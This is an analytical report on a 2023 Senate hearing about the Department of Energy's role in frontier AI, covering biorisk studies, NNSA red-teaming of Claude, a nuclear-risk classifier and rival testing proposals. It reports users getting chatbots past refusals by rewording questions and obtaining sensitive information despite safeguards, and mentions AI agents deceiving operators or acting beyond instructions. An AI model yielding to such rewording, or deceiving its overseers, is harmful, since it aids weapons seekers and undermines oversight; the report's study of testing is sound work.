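# The September 2023 Senate Energy hearing on the Department of Energy's role in frontier AI

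## The hearing, its witnesses and what the department asked for

On 7 September 2023 the US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on artificial intelligence and the Department of Energy (DOE). The four witnesses were the department's deputy secretary, a computer scientist from one of its laboratories, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, and an executive of the company that builds the department's largest computers. The department wanted Congress to fund a large AI programme at DOE. It also offered its laboratories as a place to test advanced AI models, including whether they could help someone make a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Both proposals raised the question of whether DOE, rather than another agency, should lead the federal government's work on AI.

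### The department and its computers

DOE runs energy programmes, looks after the country's nuclear weapons through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and funds more research in the physical sciences than any other federal agency. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, Turk (2023) traced this mixture to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, and to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over afterwards and did both open and secret research. DOE is the commission's successor and still has its own intelligence branch.

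Most of DOE's science happens in 17 national laboratories, with a workforce of more than 70,000. DOE owns the laboratories, but contractors run nearly all of them. Princeton University, for instance, runs the plasma physics laboratory in New Jersey. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* (2024) also dates the use of contractors to the Manhattan Project. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one the government operates itself, according to a list published by the laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2021). Ten of the 17 come under DOE's Office of Science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. Turk told the senators that using contractors gives DOE more flexibility than using civil servants would, which matters in a field where companies pay far more than the government can.

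The laboratories own supercomputers because much of their work is simulation. Scientists use them to study weather, fusion plasmas, new materials and nuclear warheads before, or instead of, running physical experiments. The same machines can train AI models, because both jobs require enormous numbers of calculations at once and now run largely on graphics processors, the chips best suited to such work.

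The fastest of these machines are "exascale", meaning that they can do at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second. Rev's transcript of the session, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, quotes the committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, as saying "one billion calculations per second". A computer that slow would need almost 32 years to do what an exascale machine does in one second. Manchin's prepared text, *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement During a Full Committee Hearing* (Manchin, 2023), has the right figure, so either he or the transcriber dropped a word. Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), one of the witnesses, later gave the correct number.

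DOE's Office of Science and NNSA jointly set up the Exascale Computing Initiative in 2016. Wheeler (2023), in *Statement of Andrew Wheeler*, described one part of it, $258 million in grants to American technology companies, including HPE and the supercomputer maker Cray, which HPE has since bought. Another part, the Exascale Computing Project, brought together more than 1,000 people from the laboratories, universities and industry, who developed software for exascale machines. Manchin said the exascale programme his committee had authorised cost $1.8 billion. Its first machine was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which passed the exascale mark in May 2022 and, by Turk's account, had more capacity than the next four machines in the world ranking combined. HPE built Frontier and was building two more machines, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and El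 Capitan, for nuclear weapons work, at Lawrence Livermore in California.

Manchin said that China used to have the fastest computers and that the United States had now "regained the lead". Turk more carefully limited the claim to computers that were "openly benchmarked". The public ranking, the TOP500 list, covers only machines whose owners submit results, and insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems it did not enter. The United States has since lost first place on the list to LineShine, a computer in Shenzhen, which in June 2026 became the first Chinese system to take the top spot since 2017, according to TOP500 (2026). LineShine was still first in November, ahead of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But the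 main ranking is a poor guide to who has the best computers for AI. The Express Tribune (2026), carrying Reuters interviews with technology and policy experts, reported that LineShine came only fourth on a test closer to AI work.

### Who spoke, and for whom

The hearing came early in the political debate over AI. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was less than a year old. It had reached 100 million users in its first two months, which Stevens (2023) cited in *Testimony of Rick Stevens* to show how quickly the public was adopting AI. In July, the leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Senate leaders were about to open a series of forums on AI, and another hearing, the U.S. Senate's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), followed five days later. In his prepared text, Manchin described his hearing as "kicking off Senate discussions for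 the fall".

Manchin wanted a bigger role for DOE. He said Congress should strengthen existing programmes and avoid "creating duplicate new programs at other agencies", which would also have kept the work in a department his committee oversees. The senior Republican, John Barrasso of Wyoming, supported AI research at DOE but had different concerns. His remarks, in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Barrasso* (2023), move from AI in mining and oil exploration to a study that found left-wing bias in ChatGPT, and then to China and the more than 4,000 Chinese nationals working at the laboratories.

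Two of the four witnesses represented DOE, which would receive the money. David Turk was the department's second-in-command. Rick Stevens ran computing, environment and life sciences at Argonne and taught at the University of Chicago. According to AIP's *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research*, he had helped organise seven meetings at which more than 1,300 researchers discussed what AI could do for science, and was a lead author of the report behind DOE's proposal. Stevens wanted an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and told the senators that DOE was "the only agency that can do this".

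Wheeler directed HPE's research laboratories. His company had built or was building all three exascale machines, and he closed by asking for continued investment in the partnership. The remaining witness, Anna Puglisi, was a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly the government's counterintelligence officer for East Asia. She had no obvious stake in the budget. Her *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources* is about how China acquires technology and why DOE's laboratories are a target.

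The witness list in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Full Committee Hearing to Examine Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes nobody from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had written the government's guidance on AI risk, or the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research. It also includes nobody from a company developing frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. The witnesses therefore had little reason to argue that the money or the testing should go somewhere other than the department.

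DOE asked for money for an AI programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). It also asked for a part in testing other people's AI models, including by "red-teaming" them, which means trying to make a system do what it shouldn't. Neither Turk nor Stevens named a sum. The best indication of size comes from a supporter, Kaushik (2023), whose statement to the committee for the Federation of American Scientists, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role*, described a "multi-billion-dollar annual program".

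DOE did not ask to regulate AI, and nothing in Turk's testimony would have let it license models or keep them off the market. Stevens wrote that DOE could develop technical methods for assessing risk and pass them on to whoever ended up regulating AI.

### How the two hours went

The transcript carries time stamps, so it's possible to see where the time went. Opening statements took the first 38 minutes. Then came the questions:

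| Senator | Minutes (approx.) | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manchin | 8 | AI and biological weapons, testing, guardrails |
| Barrasso | 8 | Chinese nationals at the laboratories |
| Hirono | 8 | Fair treatment of Chinese researchers, disinformation |
| Murkowski | 7 | Permits, missing data in Alaska, weak passwords |
| Cortez Masto | 7 | Training a cybersecurity workforce |
| Hawley | 8 | Radioactive contamination near St. Louis |
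| Cantwell | 5 | DOE's work with NIST, workforce |
| Hoeven | 6 | Theft and copying of research |
| Kelly | 5 | Wildfires |
| Hickenlooper | 6 | Workers' fears about AI, research funding |
| King | 6 | Connecting power plants to the grid, watermarking |

Testing also came up in the opening statements, when Manchin described an exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to help them with pandemic pathogens. The main discussion of testing, with Manchin, lasted eight of the hearing's 116 minutes, and Stevens spent less than two explaining how the laboratories would do it. Cantwell returned to the subject briefly when she asked how DOE and NIST would work together. Much of Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) covered those remarks. The short time spent on testing supports the judgment in Courthouse News' *Lawmakers push for US leadership in artificial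 intelligence* that the senators were less interested in protecting Americans from AI than in staying ahead of rivals, particularly China.

Manchin said that annual Chinese investment in AI would pass $26 billion by 2026, which "dwarfs" the US government's $3.3 billion a year. This compared a forecast for China with what the United States was already spending. In his written testimony, Stevens warned that hard numbers were difficult to get, but put Chinese public investment at the time at between $2 billion and $9 billion a year, a range that includes the US figure.

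The witnesses disagreed little about the workforce. Turk argued that the best equipment would attract good people even if companies paid more. Stevens said students were already "hungry to work on AI" but lacked funded places. Puglisi wanted more attention to schools and to technical jobs that don't need an advanced degree.

The exchanges on disinformation were more substantive. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said that after the fire on Maui that summer, false posts, probably coordinated by foreign governments and generated with AI, had discouraged residents from asking for federal disaster aid. She named Russia as "a big actor", without giving a source. Stevens proposed better tools for detecting fake material, enforcement of existing law, and watermarking, which means hiding a signal in AI output so that software can recognise it later. He also wanted official sources to mark their own announcements.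 Turk admitted that the government had only some of this in place and said that FASST would help.

Nearly an hour later, Angus King of Maine returned to the subject. He had just read out a poem about Manchin and Barrasso that ChatGPT had written for him in seconds, to show his colleagues how powerful the technology was. King didn't want the government deciding what was true, but he thought people had a right to know where a film or an article came from, and he asked whether Congress could make platforms label AI material. Stevens replied that the labelling technology existed, but that it was difficult to get companies to agree on a common method and then to enforce it. He also thought a labelling law would be flawed, which FedScoop's *At Senate hearing, lawmakers zero in on federal AI research goals, risks* (2023) also reported. He said there would eventually be hundreds or thousands of AI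 generators, many of them open models from abroad, and a propagandist in Russia or China could use one that left no mark.

If some generators don't mark their output, viewers can't conclude anything from a missing watermark. Stevens proposed authenticating real recordings instead, so that a video of an actual meeting would carry a tag tracing it to its source. This seems right as far as it goes, and it fits King's principle, since a tag would identify a recording's source without establishing that its content is true. But all honest publishers would have to adopt the tags before viewers could sensibly distrust a video without one, which is a lot to ask. With an election a little over a year away, King asked the witnesses to send him their best thinking.

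Other senators asked what AI could do for their states. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked about spotting wildfires. Stevens said that camera systems still mistook fog and tractor dust for smoke, and that combining the images with records of lightning strikes would help, but nobody had fully integrated the two. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska asked about permits. Turk said that AI trained on past applications could shorten the wait, but agreed with her that it would do less for places like Alaska, where the basic mapping doesn't exist yet.

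Josh Hawley of Missouri spent his time on Jana Elementary School, near St. Louis, rather than AI. The school had closed after private tests found radioactive contamination, and Hawley asked what DOE had done since he last questioned Turk in February. Turk said the decision on further testing belonged to the Army Corps of Engineers. Hawley replied that the Corps had said for months that there was no contamination near the school, but had just removed 301 truckloads of radioactive soil from a nearby creek bank. He then asked when DOE would finish cleaning up Weldon Spring, which is the department's own responsibility. Turk didn't have the date but promised to provide it by the end of the day.

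Hawley's questions were off topic but bore on DOE's case, though nobody at the hearing made the connection. Stevens's written testimony offered the department as a "trusted neutral party" that could assess the risks of other people's AI. Hawley was talking about communities that, he said, the federal government had misled about radioactive waste since the 1950s, when DOE's predecessor ran the nuclear programme.

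## The case for testing AI models in the national laboratories

The MIT exercise that Manchin described in his opening statement was the main evidence at the hearing that chatbots could help someone make a weapon. He put the paper on the exercise into the record, and Turk called it "a real eye-opener". The discussion of testing started from it.

### The students and the chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class in which people with no scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, using several public chatbots, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and outlined how specialists obtain and work with them. They answered most questions, and when they refused,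 rewording the question often got an answer.

Soice and colleagues concluded that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them. Their classroom exercise doesn't provide enough evidence for that conclusion. It had no comparison group using only ordinary web search, so it can't show what the chatbots added. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour. They had heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics beforehand, so they had a better idea of what to ask than most beginners would. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling their work "a qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records.

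*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper from the same month, called it an open question whether the language models of the time taught such subjects better than search engines, but gave reasons to expect that they eventually would. A chatbot can combine many sources, explain a subject at a beginner's level, and raise points the beginner wouldn't have known to look up.

Manchin's opening statement followed the paper's abstract almost word for word. When he later asked questions, according to Rev's transcript, he described a study in which AI gave "clear and detailed steps to create a pandemic or bioweapon". But the paper says that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". It says the main obstacle was the lack of a publicly known pathogen suited to the purpose, more than the chatbots' limitations or safeguards.

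Puglisi made the best objection of the day when she said that many steps lie between having a genetic sequence and causing large-scale harm, and that researchers needed to look at those steps. Manchin called on Wheeler before Puglisi had finished. She spoke over him to add that there was still a lot of "biology that has to go on in between", but nobody pursued the point.

### Whether AI helps beginners

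Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since tested Puglisi's point directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

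Only nine people completed the core sequence of tasks: four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That was too few to measure AI's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval was again wide and included no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

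AI made a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study was small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tests and 47 with programming experience doing the longer ones. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

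Developers' own assessments have suggested greater risk. Zhang and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that AI gave beginners notable help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than its earlier models had. Anthropic applied the same standard to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

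Puglisi was right about 2023, and mostly still right about the summer of 2025, when people could learn what to do from a chatbot much more easily than they could gain the ability to do it. It would be a mistake to rely on that now, because the models in both studies are well behind today's, and the laboratory trial already showed people getting further with AI before they failed. Only asking a model questions would have given a far more alarming picture than the laboratory trial did, and neither kind of test can replace the other.

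### The argument from secret knowledge

Turk's case for involving DOE didn't depend on the MIT paper. He argued that companies can't judge some of these risks however hard they try. Spelled out, with the first step left implicit in his testimony, the argument goes like this:

1. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what makes the weapon hard to build.
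2. Much of that knowledge is secret, and so is the intelligence about who is trying to build one.
3. AI companies don't have this information.
4. DOE does, along with the staff and secure sites to handle it.
5. DOE therefore has to take part in the testing.

Turk argued in his written testimony that industry "cannot be fully aware of the relevant risks and threats" because much of the information belongs to the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment.

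The case for testing in the national laboratories is strong for nuclear weapons. A model's answer about weapon design may look alarming but be wrong, or look like physics coursework but supply the piece someone was missing. A company's tester who has never seen a real design can't reliably tell which answers are dangerous. DOE can't publish an answer key, because the key would itself be a guide to building the weapon.

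The argument supports a role for DOE in the testing but doesn't show that the department should run it. DOE could also pass on guidance that is safe to share and leave most of the work to companies.

The argument is weaker for biology, because its second step is much less true there. The MIT students got as far as they did using published science. Soice and colleagues thought that removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, from the models' training data would eliminate nearly all of the risk. If they were even roughly right, most of the dangerous knowledge is public, and a company can hire a virologist to assess it. Researchers outside the government ran the two studies of beginners and needed no secret information to design them.

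Other agencies also have a better claim to lead on biology. When Manchin asked what DOE could do about a threat like the one in the MIT paper, Turk named the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services as partners and said that other agencies already had many biodefence programmes. He added that the national laboratories work for those agencies too, and that DOE's intelligence branch could contribute information that isn't public. That's a reason to use the laboratories' biologists, but it doesn't make DOE indispensable. According to *AI*, a DOE web page on its national security work, the department leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, through NNSA, but "coordinates" on chemical and biological threats.

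### The argument from scale

Stevens gave a different reason for involving the laboratories, that there were too many models to evaluate by hand. He told Manchin that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and more than 100 in China, figures that Nextgov also reported. He said NIST's guidance on AI risk relied on people to evaluate each model, a manual process that "is not going to scale". He wanted DOE to test the models automatically, using its supercomputers and additional AI systems.

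A rough calculation illustrates his worry. If each of 1,100 models needed ten testers for two weeks, the work would take 22,000 person-weeks, or about 440 people working for a year. The laboratories have far more staff than that, but few know enough about weapons or pathogens to do the job. The testers would also have to start again whenever a developer released a new version.

But most of those models don't need ten specialists for two weeks. The main danger comes from the most capable ones, and Stevens wrote that the teams able to build state-of-the-art systems exist in "relatively few institutions", which produce a major system once or twice a year. If there are ten such institutions and each releases two models a year, the same testing takes 400 person-weeks, or a small office of eight people working for a year.

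There are reasons to test models behind the frontier as well. A model that anyone can download may lose its safeguards when someone modifies it, and abilities that only the best models have this year tend to appear in cheaper ones later. Soice and colleagues wanted outside experts to assess every new model larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and that would cover a great many models. A quick automatic check could identify which of them need a specialist's review. It isn't obvious that such screening would require an exascale computer, since querying a model takes far less computing than training one.

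A better argument for automation is that a model can receive an endless variety of requests, and the MIT students found that wording alone could decide whether a chatbot answered. Software can try many thousands of phrasings in two weeks, which ten people can't do. Automated testing may also reveal more of a model's abilities than human testers do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the beginners who were using them.

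Something still has to judge the answers, though, and an AI system that knows nothing secret about nuclear weapons can't recognise a dangerous answer any better than a company's tester can. For nuclear weapons, Stevens's plan therefore depends on the knowledge Turk was talking about. Testing also can't fully support the assurance Stevens hoped the government could give, that "this model is safe, it doesn't know how to build a pandemic". It can find a dangerous ability, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody asked in the right way.

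Stevens named a second task, basic research on alignment, which he described as building models that reliably "align with human values." Alignment concerns what a model will do when someone asks, whereas testing finds out what it can do. Obedience isn't enough, because a perfectly obedient model would also help someone make a weapon. Stevens said alignment was a fundamental research problem that companies, laboratories and universities didn't know how to solve.

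Stevens was right to separate alignment research from testing, but the case for giving alignment research to DOE is weaker. The work mostly doesn't need weapons secrets, and the people with the most experience of training frontier models worked at companies. In his written testimony, Stevens based his case on the size of the department's scientific and mathematical workforce and on its computers. He spent about 40 seconds on alignment at the hearing. Manchin then asked how to "put that cat back in the box", and Stevens said he didn't think anyone could.

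### What the nuclear testing produced

Turk wrote that NNSA was already working with industry to analyse what AI models produced and to develop safeguards against their misuse. DOE was also using its knowledge of nuclear weapons to study how much AI could shorten the time a country needs to develop them. He did not name any companies or give any results.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and that a pilot programme running until February 2025 let it test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. The secrecy makes sense because a specialist's questions could give away as much as the model's answers. But Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, so the public can't tell whether Claude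 could reveal anything dangerous.

In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier that outsiders could partly assess. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations with Claude into categories. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA drew up a list, after a year of red-teaming, of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

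To check the classifier without NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic handing over its users' conversations, the partners then used artificial conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

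In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were weapons-related. If the test used about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

This matters because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are very rare. Suppose that ten in every million conversations are harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic had also refined the classifier on the same kind of artificial prompts used in the test, so the test figures probably overstate its accuracy.

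The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. Anthropic first ran it on only part of Claude's traffic, and it flagged some conversations about Middle East news that had nothing to do with building weapons. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That's encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying. Someone trying to build a weapon would have good reason to sound like a student or an engineer, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted how hard it is for companies to tell a legitimate researcher from a bad actor. Nobody can count the harmful conversations the classifier missed in real use.

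The classifier supports Turk's argument, because Anthropic couldn't have written NNSA's list. It also shows that DOE can turn some of its secret knowledge into guidance that a company can use without learning the secrets. It matches part of what Stevens wanted, although the automation came only after specialists had spent a year testing one company's models by hand.

Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. Outsiders may not learn much about the results. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says that the forum will release material on the subject only after careful expert review, because publications about AI and nuclear threats could be hazardous.

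In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement, but the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted use. President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). In March, an NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" and made no exception for safety testing (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute over military use thus put DOE's best-known testing partnership in doubt, since it was voluntary and either side could end it.

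## Which agency should test frontier models

NNSA tested Claude because Anthropic agreed to let it. A programme covering every frontier developer would need an agency in charge, and the Department of Energy was the only candidate at the 2023 hearing. The programme would probably also need a law to make developers cooperate.

### DOE's claim

Manchin opposed "duplicate new programs at other agencies" because, as AIP reported, he thought DOE's supercomputers and experience with huge data sets gave it a "natural leadership" role in AI. He said other agencies already brought their AI problems to DOE's laboratories, citing one in West Virginia that used AI to search old land surveys and drilling permits for abandoned oil and gas wells on behalf of the Interior Department.

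But helping an agency use AI is different from judging whether a company's model is dangerous. Stevens's claim that DOE alone had "all the resources under one roof" was also about a different task. In Rev's transcript, he was talking about building advanced AI for science and national security, with companies and universities as partners. Testing a model takes fewer resources than building one. A tester needs access to the finished model, people who know what to look for and, for some subjects, a secure place to work. Even if DOE were the only agency able to build such systems, another agency might be better at testing them.

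Maria Cantwell of Washington was the only senator to ask about NIST. Cantwell, who also chaired the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, asked how DOE and NIST could work together on risk assessment. Stevens said they were having "good conversations" about connecting DOE's resources to NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and that NIST had joined the laboratories' working groups on assessing large models. Turk said DOE needed to do "even more with NIST", then moved on to DOE's other partners. Neither explained who would decide if the agencies disagreed.

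Nobody in the room argued that NIST, or any agency besides DOE, should lead.

### Three jobs called testing

People use "testing" for three jobs that don't have to go to the same agency. The first is designing the tests and deciding what counts as a bad result. The second is running the tests on particular models. The third is deciding, based on the results, whether a developer may release a model.

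Developing a test for nuclear weapons knowledge requires weapons designers, because the relevant facts are secret. Running the test requires staff, computers and access to the model, and a company can do much of that itself, as Anthropic did with the nuclear classifier. Deciding whether to release a model requires legal authority and a willingness to weigh its benefits against its dangers, and knowing how to build a warhead helps little with that decision.

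Turk and Stevens made a good case for DOE designing some of the tests and a fair case for it running them, but no case for it deciding whether models should be released.

### NIST's case and DOE's neutrality

NIST writes standards and generally doesn't regulate the companies that use them. Its cybersecurity guidance is already widely used, which gives it something familiar to build on. In October 2026 it built on that guidance in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, written with the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects secret government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but not DOE. The paper sets out ten voluntary practices for when AI agents do things nobody told them to during training or evaluation, including monitoring the agents, keeping evidence, shutting down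 the unwanted activity and notifying the government.

Cantwell has since become NIST's most prominent supporter in the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes her plan for NIST to write "clear, transparent, measurable" standards with help from other agencies. Publishing the standards lets developers see what they have to meet and lets outside researchers point out mistakes. But standards for some parts of nuclear testing can't be published because they would give away secrets, so even a NIST-led system would need DOE.

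DOE's claim to independence is weaker than it sounded. Stevens called DOE a "trusted neutral party" in his written testimony, but on the same page he expected its laboratories to be "a primary developer of AI models" for science and national security. Companies might help host some of those models, and he proposed research clusters to bring laboratories and industry leaders together. DOE would therefore be judging firms that it also worked with and, in some fields, developed models alongside.

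If DOE tested frontier models, it might go easy on a partner whose models its scientists rely on. It might also use a technique it learned from a rival company's confidential files. And if its laboratories built a dangerous model of their own, someone else would have to catch it.

In DOE's defence, it doesn't sell chatbots and has no shareholders, and people who have never built a large model are likely to be worse at testing one. NIST has ties to industry too, since its AI centre has depended on companies volunteering their models, which gives it a reason not to upset them. DOE is probably neutral enough to run tests, provided the testers work separately from the people building models and someone outside can check their results.

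DOE would be a bad choice to decide whether frontier models can be released, as its own history shows. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the promotion interfered with the regulation, and in 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Who got which job, 2023 to 2025

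The first proposals after the hearing gave both agencies a role. In October 2023 Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, home to two of the nuclear weapons laboratories, introduced the TEST AI Act. Under the bill, NIST and DOE would have signed an agreement to set up joint testbeds, which are facilities for testing AI systems under controlled conditions, including secret facilities where necessary. A summary from Luján's office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, credits NIST with experience in managing AI risk and DOE with the strongest technical expertise. It also describes DOE as the only agency with the computing and data needed "to build and test advanced AI systems", which again treats building and testing as one thing.

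The bill had Republican support, including from John Thune, who is now the Senate majority leader. Congress didn't pass it before its term ended in January 2025.

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed DOE to develop tools and testbeds for evaluating whether AI models could contribute to nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. It directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming. Neither agency could keep a model off the market. The order also required developers of models above a certain size to report their own test results to the Commerce Department.

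In November 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which included DOE and ten of its laboratories, along with the defence, homeland security and health departments. The government thus chose NIST to lead, with DOE as one of the specialist members.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That ended the White House's instructions to DOE, but the department could still work with willing companies, and NNSA's project with Anthropic continued. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have weapons expertise.

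CAISI appears to have changed its name again since. The October 2026 guidance comes from NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The repeated renaming points to a weakness in NIST's position, since no law specifically establishes its AI centre and each administration can reshape it. S. 3952, a bill by Indiana Republican Todd Young that Cantwell co-sponsored, would establish the centre in law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

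### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, who had pressed Turk about radioactive waste in 2023, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a law that would instead give the testing to DOE. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would make testing compulsory for the largest models.

It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as the reporting rule in Biden's order. A computer running at exactly exascale speed would need more than three years to do that many, though AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which such machines can do several times faster. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

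Developers of these systems would have to take part in a DOE evaluation programme and hand over whatever it needed on request. That could include:

- the system's code
- the data used to train it
- its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy
- details of its design and training

Nobody could release a covered system, including as a public download, without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The rules would also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use, so a small firm adapting a large downloadable model could face the same minimum fine as the company that built it.

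DOE would have 90 days to set up the programme. It would run secret tests, use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a report on the risks it found. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. The bill also calls for options on nationalisation if superintelligence looks likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

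FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* correctly reported that systems would be "sidelined" until their developers complied. But the bill sets no pass mark and gives DOE no explicit power to reject a model because of its results. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model was likely to help terrorists, and release it anyway. DOE would invent and run the tests, but the developer would decide whether to release the model until Congress makes a permanent system.

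DOE might still be able to hold models back in practice, because the bill doesn't define "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation. If participating meant waiting for DOE's report, a slow evaluation would have the same effect as a ban. A time limit would easily fix this, and it's odd that the sponsors left one out.

The computing threshold is also open to criticism. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, and a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large general one. Requiring an act of Congress to change the number makes this worse, because AI is moving so quickly. But a developer can check the threshold before training begins, without anyone having to agree on what counts as dangerous. It would be more sensible to keep it and let DOE add smaller models that appear dangerous in a quick screening test.

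DOE's programme may do its weapons work less well because it would also have to cover so many other subjects. The "adverse AI incidents" it would study include threats to critical infrastructure, AI systems deceiving their operators, and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. DOE's secret knowledge would not help it study labour markets. The definition of losing control is also very broad. It covers any system behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming", which read literally includes a chatbot that writes six sentences when asked for five. This breadth does less damage than it might, because the definition determines what DOE studies, not whom it fines.

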